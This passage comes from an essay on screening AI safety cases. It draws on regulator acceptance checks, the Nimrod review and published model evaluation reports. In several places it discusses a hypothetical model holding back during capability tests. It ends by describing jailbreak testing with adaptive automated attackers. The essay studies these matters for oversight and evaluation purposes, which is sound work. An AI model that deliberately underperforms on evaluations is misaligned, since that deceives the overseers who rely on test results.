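Expressive sufficiency also belongs in screening, but it is easier to abuse because a reviewer who dislikes a conclusion can always complain that the argument is unclear. To prevent this, the screener can treat all the evidence, assumptions and warrants as accurate and ask whether a reader could reach the conclusion from them. If not, something is missing, and the screener can say where. An objection that disappears when this material is treated as accurate is about whether the author's claims are true, and should wait for the substantive review.

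Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its steps fit together, so that each step is given exactly the claim it needs and not a similar one. It is sound if the steps are also justified well enough to accept. For example, a screener could notice that the developer tested an early version of Model M but drew a conclusion about the released one, but whether that difference matters is a question of soundness.

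The criticism and defeat step is substantive assessment. The standard lists six attributes for the reviewer to consider, and most of them apply directly to Version C, the developer's fullest account. Coverage concerns whether the tasks represent all the ways of breaking into a network. Dependency concerns whether the two specialists drew on the same records and share the same blind spots. Robustness concerns how far a score of 3 lies below the threshold of 8. The other three attributes are definition, directness and relevance. The standard warns that an argument can look weak at this step only because the author expressed it badly, so a substantive reviewer may sometimes have to send a document back for screening.

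After these steps, the standard adds an audit of the evidence, in which the reviewer checks that each item exists and supports the claim. Part of the audit belongs to screening and part to substantive review, because a screener can ask to see a report, but someone with expertise has to decide what it shows.

### A structural test

These rules can be combined into a test that a screener could apply to any safety argument. The screener draws the argument as a directed graph, with each statement as a point and an arrow running from each piece of support to the claim it supports. Arrows that support a claim jointly count as one inference. The argument passes if it meets four conditions:

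- Every claim has support.
- Every chain, traced backwards, ends in evidence that a reviewer could locate or in an assumption that the author has declared.
- Every inference carries a warrant, which the author has written down unless all the intended readers would supply the same one.
- No claim supports itself, either directly or through other claims.

The combination is a proposal, although most of it comes from existing engineering practice. Kelly's second step covers unsupported claims, and the GSN standard forbids circular arguments. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires a completed argument to be a connected graph that ends in evidence, assumptions or accepted risks. The condition on warrants is stricter than CAE or GSN, which both let an author link a claim to its support without explaining the connection. For AI, Lee and colleagues propose a "validator"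 that government bodies or accredited outsiders would use to check that safety cases are complete and consistent. It would also assess whether safety controls still work, so it would cover both stages of review.

Because a document is finite, the bans on unsupported claims and circles already force every chain to end somewhere. The condition on endings determines which endings are acceptable. Warrants raise a similar problem, because a warrant is itself a statement. A sceptic could demand support for it, then a warrant for that support, and so on forever. The test avoids this regress by requiring only the warrant. The substantive reviewer decides which warrants need evidence.

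The table shows the graphs for Versions B and C, with one inference in each row:

| Version | Support | Claim | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | The opinion of the head of security testing | Model M cannot carry out a network intrusion without human help | None |
| B | A score of 3 out of 40 | The same | None |
| C | The specialists' records of past intrusions | An attacker needs all four steps | Unwritten: the next intrusion will need what every past one needed |
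| C | A score of 3 out of 40 after training on similar tasks, with refusals off and ten attempts at each; the assumption that the model did not hold back | Model M cannot do most of the tasks | Unwritten: a model that fails after that much effort lacks the ability |
| C | The two claims above; the assumptions about further training and better tools | Model M cannot carry out a network intrusion without human help | Written: a model that fails most of these tasks should fail at a whole intrusion |

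Version B fails because both of its inferences lack a warrant, and readers would supply different warrants depending on how difficult they guessed the tasks were. SCSC calls such a gap a "leap of faith". In its example, an author argues that a factory press is safe to operate because a cage surrounds the drive belts. The author can close the gap by stating that the main hazard is the machinery trapping an operator's hands and that the cage prevents this. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software could mark an incomplete step with the side-claim "something missing here", and a screener could return Version B with that label on both inferences.

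Without the warrant, a reader also cannot tell how much the score is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure that compares the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for worthless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a harmless model would score 3 or lower nine times in ten. A dangerous model that could just reach the threshold of 8 would score that low about 3 times in 100 if it tried its best, which gives a value of 0.94. But if it refused most of the tasks and scored that low eight times in ten, the value would fall to 0.06. Version B does not state whether the testers switched off refusals, so a reader cannot choose between these values. Bloomfield and Rushby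 mostly prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high" to exact numbers, but the reader could not give a rough rating either.

Version C passes even though the developer left two warrants unwritten, because Adelard's exception for steps the audience understands well applies to both. A screener who is unsure whether the exception applies can ask two colleagues to write the missing warrant separately, then compare their answers. If the answers differ, the developer should write the warrant.

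### Hard cases

A developer might write that "there is expert consensus that Model M cannot carry out an intrusion". This fails the test for the same reason as Version A, even though it cites more experts. It could pass if the developer named the experts, reported how many disagreed, and explained why their agreement is a good guide to what the model can do. The substantive reviewer would then have to check whether the experts had reached their views independently or had all read the same test report. Lee and colleagues list expert consensus among the indirect measures that AI developers use when they have no settled correct answer to test against, and note that it weakens the deductive basis of a safety argument.

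Developers can also appeal to a published standard instead of experts. This is easier to screen because a reader can look up the standard, but the standard may not include the reasoning behind it. *Using argumentation to evaluate software assurance standards* describes an attempt to write out the argument behind one use of the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating software security. The review found 121 problems, including vague wording and missing requirements for evidence that would have greatly increased confidence.

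Another difficult case is an evidence label that doesn't identify a specific document, such as "internal red-team report". On a diagram, this looks the same as a reference to a real document. A screener can ask whether a reviewer could find the item, which requires at least a title, a date and an owner. Bloomfield and Rushby would also expect details of the tests and of the software version tested. If the developer has a good reason to keep the report secret, it can still identify the document and say who has been allowed to read it. If the report doesn't exist yet, the developer can show this in GSN by putting a hollow diamond beneath the claim, which marks it as undeveloped.

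The structural test will not catch a citation to a real report that does not support the developer's claim, because the item exists, the arrow is in place and the warrant may be reasonable. Catching it requires reading the report, which is part of the substantive review. The mismatch can be subtle. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, developers have thoroughly checked the procedure that decides whether a test result is correct, but they checked it against the previous version of the system. The requirements have since changed, so the evidence is worth nothing without further information. A screener who notices such a mismatch should raise it, but a pass does not mean that anyone has checked the citations.

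A circular argument can look more complete than an honest one because every claim in it has support. Suppose the developer of Model M wants to show that the model did not hold back during the tests. It argues that holding back takes planning skill, which the model lacks. It supports this with real test results, the model's low scores on planning tests, and adds that the scores are reliable because the model does not hold back. The screener will find the circle only by drawing the claim about reliable scores as support for the claim about planning. Software can detect loops in a finished graph, but a person may first have to recognise that "does not hold back" and "performs to the best of its ability" are the same claim. The developer could escape the circle by finding independent evidence or by declaring the point as an assumption, as it does in Version C.

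A false warrant passes the screen. The warrant in Version C is that a model that fails most of the tasks should fail at a whole intrusion. Suppose each task tests one of the four steps, and an attacker needs only one success at each step. A model that solved one task for each step would fail 36 of the 40 tasks, yet it might get into a company whose weaknesses matched the four tasks it could do. The warrant is therefore wrong, and so is the threshold of 8. Model M solved only three tasks, so it solved none for at least one step, and the developer could base a better warrant on that. The substantive reviewer can find this error and suggest the repair because the developer wrote the warrant down.

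### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Requiring written reasons may exclude some real knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, as when they recognise a face. A tester who has read hundreds of transcripts of AI systems attacking networks might see at once that Model M is far from succeeding, yet be unable to list the signs. A screen that rejects this judgement loses information. It also favours people who write well, and it might tempt the tester to invent reasons that had nothing to do with the judgement.

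One answer is to collect such judgements in a way that others can check. In structured elicitation, an organiser puts a precisely worded question to several experts and records each person's estimate before they discuss it. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts also answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and those who do better count for more in the combined estimate. A tester's past predictions can serve the same purpose if somebody recorded them at the time. Bloomfield and Rushby note that 95% confidence can mean expecting to be wrong one time in twenty, and an organiser can compare that rate with the record.

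An expert judgement supported by a track record passes the structural test without special exemption. The evidence is the record of earlier predictions, and the warrant is that someone who has usually been right about similar systems is probably right about this one. The developer has stated reasons for trusting the expert, although none of them concern how the model works. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend separating the argument that a system is safe from the argument for having confidence in it, and a track record belongs in the second. It gives a substantive reviewer less to examine, because the reviewer cannot go through the steps behind the judgement to find a mistake.

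Whether a track record can replace reasons depends on how the expert acquired the skill. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn its patterns. Someone who predicts every week whether a model will solve a certain kind of task, and sees the result the next day, may meet these conditions. The medical specialist whose brief diagnosis the Australian judges were willing to admit may also meet them.

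Predictions about rare disasters do not meet the conditions for trusting expert judgment without stated reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the failure rates required of the most critical systems, such as one in a billion per hour, lie outside any individual's experience. Even a long run of correct predictions does not prove that an expert is reliable, because one who is wrong one time in ten would still get 30 in a row right about 4 times in 100. New AI systems also differ from those the expert learned from. A developer therefore needs to give reasons about the system itself, and if the developer has none, better elicitation of expert judgment will not supply them. Bloomfield and Rushby write that an assurance case can express the reasons for believing that a system is safe but "cannot create these reasons". They add that systems built with machine learning may lack the kind of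 design that could provide such reasons.

The argument from tacit knowledge is stronger when an expert has doubts. A reviewer who accepts an unexplained assurance may approve a dangerous system, while one who takes an unexplained worry seriously usually loses only some time. Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction between doubts and defeaters allows for this, since a doubt need not be precise at first. If the tester feels that something is odd about how Model M fails, the reviewer can allow a few days to find out what it is. The tester might reread the transcripts and notice that the model tends to stop just before the action that would have solved the task. The developer would then have to answer a specific challenge to the assumption that the model did not hold back.

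## Acceptance checks used by nuclear, medical and offshore regulators

Regulators of reactors, drugs and medical devices already screen many of the long technical submissions they receive. They designed these checks for their own industries, but the checks show how screening works in routine use.

A first check can test whether a document contains every required item (completeness), whether it has enough information for a specialist to carry out the full review (sufficiency for review), or whether its author explains how the evidence leads to the conclusion (reasoning).

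A document can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose a form for Model M has one box for the conclusion and another for the test results. Version B, which gives only an opinion and a score, fills both boxes, so it is complete. It is not sufficient for review because it does not describe the tasks. If the developer attached the full test records, a specialist could start the review, but the document would still contain no reasoning.

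### Nuclear reactors

A company needs permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor, and often to change one that is already running. The rule for new applications is 10 CFR 2.101 (eCFR, *Filing of application*). The NRC generally decides within 30 days whether an application is complete enough to enter in its official register. If it is not, the NRC must tell the applicant how the application falls short. In selected cases the NRC also considers whether the application is technically adequate, and the decision then generally takes 60 days.

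The NRC's *Draft RG 1.206 C.2.4* (2016) separates the completeness review from the technical sufficiency review. The completeness review checks that the applicant has submitted what the rules require. The technical sufficiency review checks that the information has enough scope and depth for staff to carry out the detailed review within a predictable time.

For changes to existing plants, the current procedure is LIC-109, which NRC's *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026) lists among its guidance. NRC's *Acceptance Review Procedures*, an early draft of what appears to have become LIC-109, describes the process, though the time limits may have changed since. A project manager checks the paperwork and looks for required analyses that the company has only promised to send. Technical specialists look for missing analyses, obvious problems and approved methods used outside their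 limits. To judge whether the information is sufficient, a specialist may consider how many questions a first reading raises and how serious they are.

NRC staff aim to finish the acceptance check within 30 days, or 60 for a general technical report that other applications can cite. If they find the application unacceptable, they call the company, which can try to justify what it left out. They then send a letter listing the missing information, which the company usually has 10 to 15 days from the call to supply. If it doesn't, or its answer is inadequate, the NRC rejects the application. Even if the company withdraws first, the NRC records the deficiencies in its letter, partly so that other companies can learn from them. An application that passes the check may still fail the full review.

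The draft includes worked examples of how to decide whether to accept an application. In one, a company with several reactors on a site wants to adopt a new method for estimating how much radioactive material an accident would release. NRC guidance calls for analyses of four accidents. The company has done three of them for one reactor and promises the rest later, so the staff should not accept the application. They might accept it if the company had explained why its plant did not need the missing analyses, or if it had finished all the work but forgotten to attach some of it and could send the rest quickly.

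Another check comes closer to testing reasoning. It applies when a company wants to change its reactor fuel and cites a method that the NRC has not approved. If the NRC is already reviewing the method for general use, the company normally has to wait. Otherwise, the staff may accept the application only if the company fully justifies why the method gives a cautious safety limit. A company that uses an approved method within its limits does not have to repeat the reasoning behind it, because the NRC has already examined that reasoning. The developer of Model M has no approved set of intrusion tasks to cite, so it has to explain its choice of tasks, as it does in Version C.

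The draft defines an acceptable application as one with enough information for the staff to "complete" the detailed review, but elsewhere it requires only enough to "begin" it. "Begin" is the more realistic standard for AI safety cases. Nobody has settled what a full review of such a case must cover, so a screener could rarely promise that reviewers would have everything they needed to finish.

### Medical devices and drugs

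The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to keep expert judgement out of its first check on medical devices. Makers of many devices must send it a notification, called a 510(k), in which they argue that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under FDA's *Refuse to Accept Policy for 510(k)s* (2022), a lead reviewer uses a checklist to decide within 15 days, with a supervisor's agreement, whether to accept the submission. The checklist includes the device's design and labelling, how it compares with the older device, whether it contains software, and the full reports of any performance tests.

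The company can respond to a refusal by sending only the missing items, without paying a new fee. If it doesn't do so within 180 days, the FDA treats the submission as withdrawn. The lead reviewer can also ask for missing items informally before deciding. If the FDA misses its 15-day deadline, the submission goes to full review anyway.

The policy separates the completeness of a submission from the quality of its data. If a test report is present but its results look too weak, the lead reviewer must still mark that item "yes". The reviewer can record the concern as an "observation", which the company does not yet have to answer. A company may also omit an item or depart from the FDA's guidance if it gives a reason. At this stage the reviewer checks only that the company has given a reason, and leaves assessing the reason until the full review.

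This makes the check predictable, but some bare assertions would pass. Suppose a regulator applied the FDA's rule to Model M and required the developer to link its test tasks to a real intrusion. The developer could write, "We have omitted this because our head of security testing considers it unnecessary," and the item would count as present. A reviewer screening for reasoning would have to return it and ask why the head of security testing thinks so.

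Under the policy, the FDA should refuse a document so disorganised or badly written that staff cannot find or understand the information they need. This resembles the comprehension step in Kelly's method for reviewing assurance arguments.

The FDA has changed how strict the check is more than once. Its checklists from the 1990s dealt mostly with administrative items, so it accepted many inadequate submissions and staff had to write long letters asking for what was missing. In December 2012 it issued a more detailed policy. According to Medtech Insight's *Industry, FDA Start To Settle Into 510(k) Refuse-To-Accept Program*, the FDA turned away almost 60% of fiscal 2013 510(k) submissions at least once. Companies complained that it was being too strict.

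The refusal rate then fell. In October 2023 the FDA made an electronic template compulsory for most 510(k)s, and submissions on the template go through a technical screening instead of the acceptance review (FDA, *510(k) Submission Process*). About 4% fail the screening, according to Josh Nipper, an FDA official, who put the earlier refusal rate at around 25% (Craven 2024, *MedCon*). The screening still catches a missing justification or an irrelevant attachment, but Nipper stressed that it is "not an adequacy review for substantive issues".

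The 60% and 4% figures come from different checks, and a template that prompts companies for each item makes accidental omissions less likely. The fall therefore does not show that companies now make better arguments. The template can also replace omissions with wrong answers. Nipper's reviewers complained that it was "too easy just to check no" on questions about whether a topic applied to a device. Unlike a blank box, a wrong "no" is noticeable only to a screener who knows something about the device.

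Reviewers can also find it hard to ignore a submission's quality during an acceptance check. Lawyers who follow the industry write in FDA Law Blog's *The Rise of eSTAR for Medical Device De Novo Submissions* (2023) that the acceptance review sometimes "crosses into substantive issues". A regulator may also benefit from refusing submissions too readily. The FDA has agreed to targets for how fast it reviews 510(k)s, and the time counts only from when it receives a submission that it accepts. A reviewer of AI safety cases and evaluation reports with similar targets could improve its figures by sending documents back. Publishing refusal rates would expose this. The FDA also limits it with a rule that a submission goes forward if the check runs late.

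The FDA later accepts most of the applications it first turns away, at least for the highest-risk devices, which need its premarket approval. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) counts these applications together with requests for major changes to approved devices. The FDA turned away 12% of them at the first attempt in the 2023 fiscal year, and 7% in the 2026 fiscal year up to the end of June. Over the four years it turned away 25 applications, and it had accepted 21 of those by that date. Accepted applications then face a second check, called filing, at which the FDA refused between 1% and 3% a year.

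New drug applications also go through a filing check. Under 21 CFR 314.101, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review". It may refuse one that lacks required information "on its face". If it refuses, it sends a letter listing the deficiencies.

A drug company that disagrees with a refusal can ask for an informal conference within 30 days. If it still wants a review afterwards, it can require the FDA to file the application "over protest", with or without corrections. This helps protect against a screener who refuses a document because its conclusion is unwelcome. However, the FDA may still reject the application for the same gaps after the full review.

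### Offshore safety cases

In British offshore regulation, "acceptance" instead means permission to go ahead, given at the end of the full assessment. Britain introduced the system after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Under regulations from 2015, the operator of a production installation must normally send its safety case to the regulator at least six months before operations begin, and may not start until the regulator has accepted it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assesses safety cases together with the government's environmental regulator for offshore oil and gas.

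The safety case must include enough detail to show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and arranged to control them. The operator has to show that its precautions are adequate, so a list of hazards and precautions would not be enough. HSE therefore tests reasoning more directly than either American regulator. But the regulations do not create a separate first check, so HSE's specialists examine reasoning and evidence in the same assessment. An operator can appeal against a refusal.

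The table compares what the regulators test and when:

| | Time allowed | Chance to repair | Completeness | Sufficiency for review | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, changes to a reactor (draft procedure) | 30 days | Usually 10 to 15 days | Yes | Yes | Partly, for instance when the company relies on an unapproved method |
| FDA, 510(k) acceptance checklist | 15 days | 180 days | Yes | Only through the choice of items on the checklist | Only whether a reason is present for an omission or departure |
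| FDA, new drugs | 60 days | The company can correct the application, or insist on a review | Yes | Yes | Not as a separate test |
| HSE, offshore installations | Case normally due six months before operation | Appeal against refusal | During the full assessment | During the full assessment | During the full assessment |

None of these regulators routinely checks, before the full review, whether the author has explained each step from the evidence to the conclusion, so the structural test in the previous section would add something new. The closest precedent for this test is the NRC's treatment of unapproved methods.

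### What a check could have caught in the Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a duct carrying very hot air. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

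The safety case looked much as people expected, with a list of hazards and a process for classifying the risk from each. But Haddon-Cave found that the people working on it widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the hot duct was one of them.

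According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the task. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not read them. The project team approved the work and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

A reasons check works only if somebody reads the document, but a reader with hardly any knowledge of aircraft could have used one to catch the open and unclassified hazards in the Nimrod safety case. The claim that the aircraft was acceptably safe depended on every serious hazard being under control, and the document gave no support for this in many cases. An NRC project manager would have recognised the recommendations for further work as promised information.

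The screener could also have asked for the missing warrant behind "safe anyway", which would have been something like "an aircraft that has flown for 30 years without a catastrophic fire will continue to do so". With the warrant written down, a reader could see that the argument assumed both that nothing important had changed and that 30 years was long enough for a rare fault to appear.

Reviewers need a substantive assessment to decide whether those assumptions are true. The aircraft were ageing, and the RAF had added mid-air refuelling in 1982, long after the original design. A clean record is also weak evidence about rare accidents. A fleet that averaged one catastrophic fire per 100,000 flying hours would still have about a 5% chance of flying 300,000 hours without one.

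The "tolerable" rating would have been harder for a screen to catch. If the project team had written that a fire was unlikely because fuel rarely leaked in that part of the aircraft, the argument would have passed. Only someone who examined the aircraft's design and maintenance records could have established how often fuel leaked there and whether it could reach the duct. Haddon-Cave found many other errors of fact and analysis in the safety case, and a screen would have missed most of them.

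The later rating also shows how a completeness check can make a document worse. An author who knows that open hazards lead to refusal can close them by rating each one. The screener should therefore ask for the reason behind each rating. Haddon-Cave complained more generally that safety cases tend to argue that a system is safe instead of looking for what could make it unsafe. Version C partly remedies this by asking the author to name a result that would change the conclusion.

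### Limits of the comparison

The NRC, the FDA and HSE have legal power to refuse submissions. A company that fails their checks cannot make a proposed change, sell the product or start operations, so it has a strong reason to fix its submission. AI laws that require reports from developers generally do not require an official's approval before release. A screener of AI safety cases may therefore have to rely on the developer's own promise to wait for approval.

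These regulators can keep their checklists fairly short because agreed technical standards already settle much of what a submission must cover. When NRC guidance names four accidents to analyse, a reviewer can quickly see if one is missing, and the company does not have to defend the choice of four. The FDA can compare a new device with an older one. AI developers have no agreed list of tests, so a checklist borrowed from the FDA would be too weak unless it also checked the developer's reasoning.

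The time limits might not transfer well either. Version C assumes that tools for directing Model M will not get much better within six months. If the developer took the FDA's full 180 days to repair its safety case, those six months would be almost over before the full review began. The NRC's 10 to 15 days suits AI better, at least where the developer has already done the work and only needs to write it down.

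Finally, these regulators have long experience of the hazards they check for. An NRC specialist knows which analyses a change to a reactor normally needs, so a missing one stands out. A screener of AI safety cases has seen few complete examples and may not notice that the developer has left out a whole type of attack. More experience would help, but it can also make people complacent. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying helped convince people that they did not need to look for hazards.

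## Whether published model evaluation reports give reasons for their conclusions

Screeners could gain some of that experience from the evaluation reports that AI developers already publish. Since 2025, several researchers have read these reports closely and recorded what developers left out, although screening was not their aim.

An evaluation report can lack data, a method or a warrant. Data are missing when the developer relies on a result without publishing it. The method is missing when the developer publishes a score without explaining how the testers obtained it. The warrant is missing when the developer gives a score and a conclusion but no reason to think the score supports the conclusion. Only a missing warrant is a failure of reasoning, though missing data or methods can still stop a reviewer from checking a clear argument.

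### Strong test results and reassuring conclusions

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had concluded about their models' ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. His main criticism was that the companies usually did not explain why their models' results, which were often strong, indicated safety. He did not score the reports, and he described his examples of poor testing as "cherry-picked".

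One of Stein-Perlman's examples is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which implied that o3 could not yet do so. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 equalled or beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be informative. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI did not explain how these scores led to its conclusion or what results would have changed it.

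OpenAI published data in this case but didn't explain why the data supported its conclusion. It could have argued, for example, that good written answers are of little use to a novice who lacks practical skills. A reviewer could then have asked for a study of novices.

Developers also left out some of their data. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at attacking three simulated networks, but gave no scores. Google DeepMind cited open-ended red-team testing when it judged Gemini 2.5 Pro, but published only the results of six multiple-choice tests.

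For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic published thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. But Anthropic had already said that Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities, so a somewhat weaker model might have them too.

Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an example of a missing method. Anthropic scored the model at 0.24 on some AI research tasks and its predecessor at 0.21. METR, an outside evaluator, had earlier scored the predecessor at 0.51 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for the predecessor was therefore ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic had been worse at elicitation (drawing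 out what a model can do), but he could not tell from the report.

The same model also provides an example of a missing warrant. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that one set of biology tests had become so easy that it could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on those tests and did not mention its earlier view. Anthropic may have had a good reason to rely on the tests again, but readers needed to know what it was.

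Small choices of method can greatly change a score. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts at each task and got about 0.72. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt will solve about 10% of the tasks with one attempt each and about 65% with ten. Version C, the fullest account of the invented Model M, therefore states the number of attempts.

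Meta concluded from low scores on its own cyber tests that its model was not dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought Meta's conclusion was true but its reasoning was bad.

Some conclusions did come with reasons. For one type of hacking challenge, Anthropic explained that a model without the skills the challenge tested would be unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to give experts much help. This is the same kind of warrant as in Version C.

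The analysis is one author's reading, and no commenter identifies their comment as a company's reply. In a comment on the GreaterWrong copy of the post, one reader defended Anthropic's very high thresholds, arguing that current tests are such a poor guide to practical usefulness that even a high score need not be alarming. That may be right, but the reader had to supply this reason, and agreed that Anthropic should be more open about its reasoning. In another comment, Stein-Perlman doubted that companies' test results affect their decisions much in practice.

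The companies soon changed their conclusions about newer models. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that by late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They now relied on safeguards, such as software that blocks harmful answers. This does not prove that o3 was dangerous, because it was an earlier model.

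The change also gave the companies new claims to justify. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards against misuse worked, although not a full safety case. xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" but did not explain what they were. Google DeepMind stated, without justification, that its security met a certain level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Stein-Perlman found this "totally credible", but a screener who agreed with him could still ask for the reasons.

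### Three reports compared with STREAM

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti published a more systematic study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, the proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They chose the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available.

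For most of the tests, two of the three authors separately judged whether the developer had met each item in the standard fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled any disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

Some of STREAM's 28 items are alternatives to each other, and the study counts 23. Across all developers and tests, 16 of these were met at least partly at least once, and eight were met fully. No single test came close to 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

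The developers left out different things, as these examples show:

| Item | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores on a virology test | Yes | Yes | No | Data |
| Confidence intervals for the model's score on that test | No | No | Yes | Data |
| An example question from any test | No | No | No | Method |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No | Method |
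| Specific results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No | Warrant |

A developer that can name a result that would have changed its conclusion must have some view of what the scores mean, although naming that result does not itself provide a warrant. Reed and colleagues note that Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how results on several tests would combine to show a higher risk. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use. A company may therefore have a warrant that does not appear in its public report.

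Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, not with human scores, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be worrying. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison on the virology test favours Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version.

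The o3 report shows how a missing detail about method can mislead readers. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The recommendation came too late for OpenAI to follow, and OpenAI disclosed which format it had used. But a reader who did not know how much easier that format was might have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

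These totals are a poor measure of reasoning. By a rough count, only four of STREAM's 28 items concern the step from results to conclusion: which threat a test is relevant to, which results would rule a capability in or out, how the evidence connects to the overall conclusion, and what would falsify that conclusion. Most of the others concern data and method, so a developer could double its score without giving any more reasons for its conclusions.

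The sample is also small. Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports, so typical ones were probably worse. All three authors had helped to write STREAM, and the developers had published their reports before it existed. The authors accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a much shorter list for academic papers. Journals and conferences would reject a paper without review if it omitted the exact model version, how that model compares with the most capable ones, or, where relevant, whether its reasoning mode was on. Authors could comply by adding about two sentences. This screen would check that a paper reports these details of its method, but not that it gives reasons for its conclusions.

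### Missing facts about the evaluators

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) studied a broader sample of 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, 13 written by developers and seven by outside testers. It scored how thoroughly each report covered nine topics, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The scores covered only the reporting, so an evaluator who openly explained why nobody had reviewed the work would get full marks for that topic.

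The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested, with an average of 1.25, and how they had tested it, with 1.15. They did much worse on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes conflicts of interest. Of the 20 reports:

- 12 described the evaluators' expertise, but only 3 their background;
- 7 covered resources such as access to the model, computing power and time;
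- 3 covered the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even these tended to describe the people who took the tests for comparison with the model;
- 4 stated whether anyone had checked the work before publication;
- none stated explicitly what would make its findings out of date.

The testers' access and time are part of the method. A low score means less if they had two days than if they had two months. Conflicts of interest affect how far a reader trusts the data, but an argument can be complete without mentioning them. In Version C, for example, the developer does not say who paid its two specialists, but a reader can still follow its reasoning.

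A statement of what would make the findings out of date, such as the six-month assumption in Version C, is closer to the reasoning because it limits the conclusion.

Staufer and colleagues come closest to measuring warrants with their justification score, which covers the reasons for choosing a method and for interpreting results in a certain way. The average score was 1.10, and only four reports got full marks. Three of the seven reports by outside testers did (one from Apollo Research and two from government AI safety institutes), compared with one of the 13 by developers (Cohere's). These numbers are too small to show that outside testers generally explain themselves better.

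Most of these omissions broke no rule. Staufer and colleagues also read 21 regulations, voluntary standards and company policies. Only eight covered disclosure about the integrity of an evaluation, and two covered the evaluators' access and resources. One of the ten experts they interviewed said people leave out details about evaluators because they run out of time or think the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

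### A conclusion from the GPT-6 Astra system card

Developers have released much stronger models since these studies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, covers the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. One of its safety conclusions is that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

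OpenAI bases this conclusion partly on two kinds of test, both run without the extra safeguards that protect the released product. The first measured how often the models refused a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Astra refused at high rates, and Sol at lower rates. In the second, automated attackers held conversations with the models and adjusted their approach after each answer. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too.

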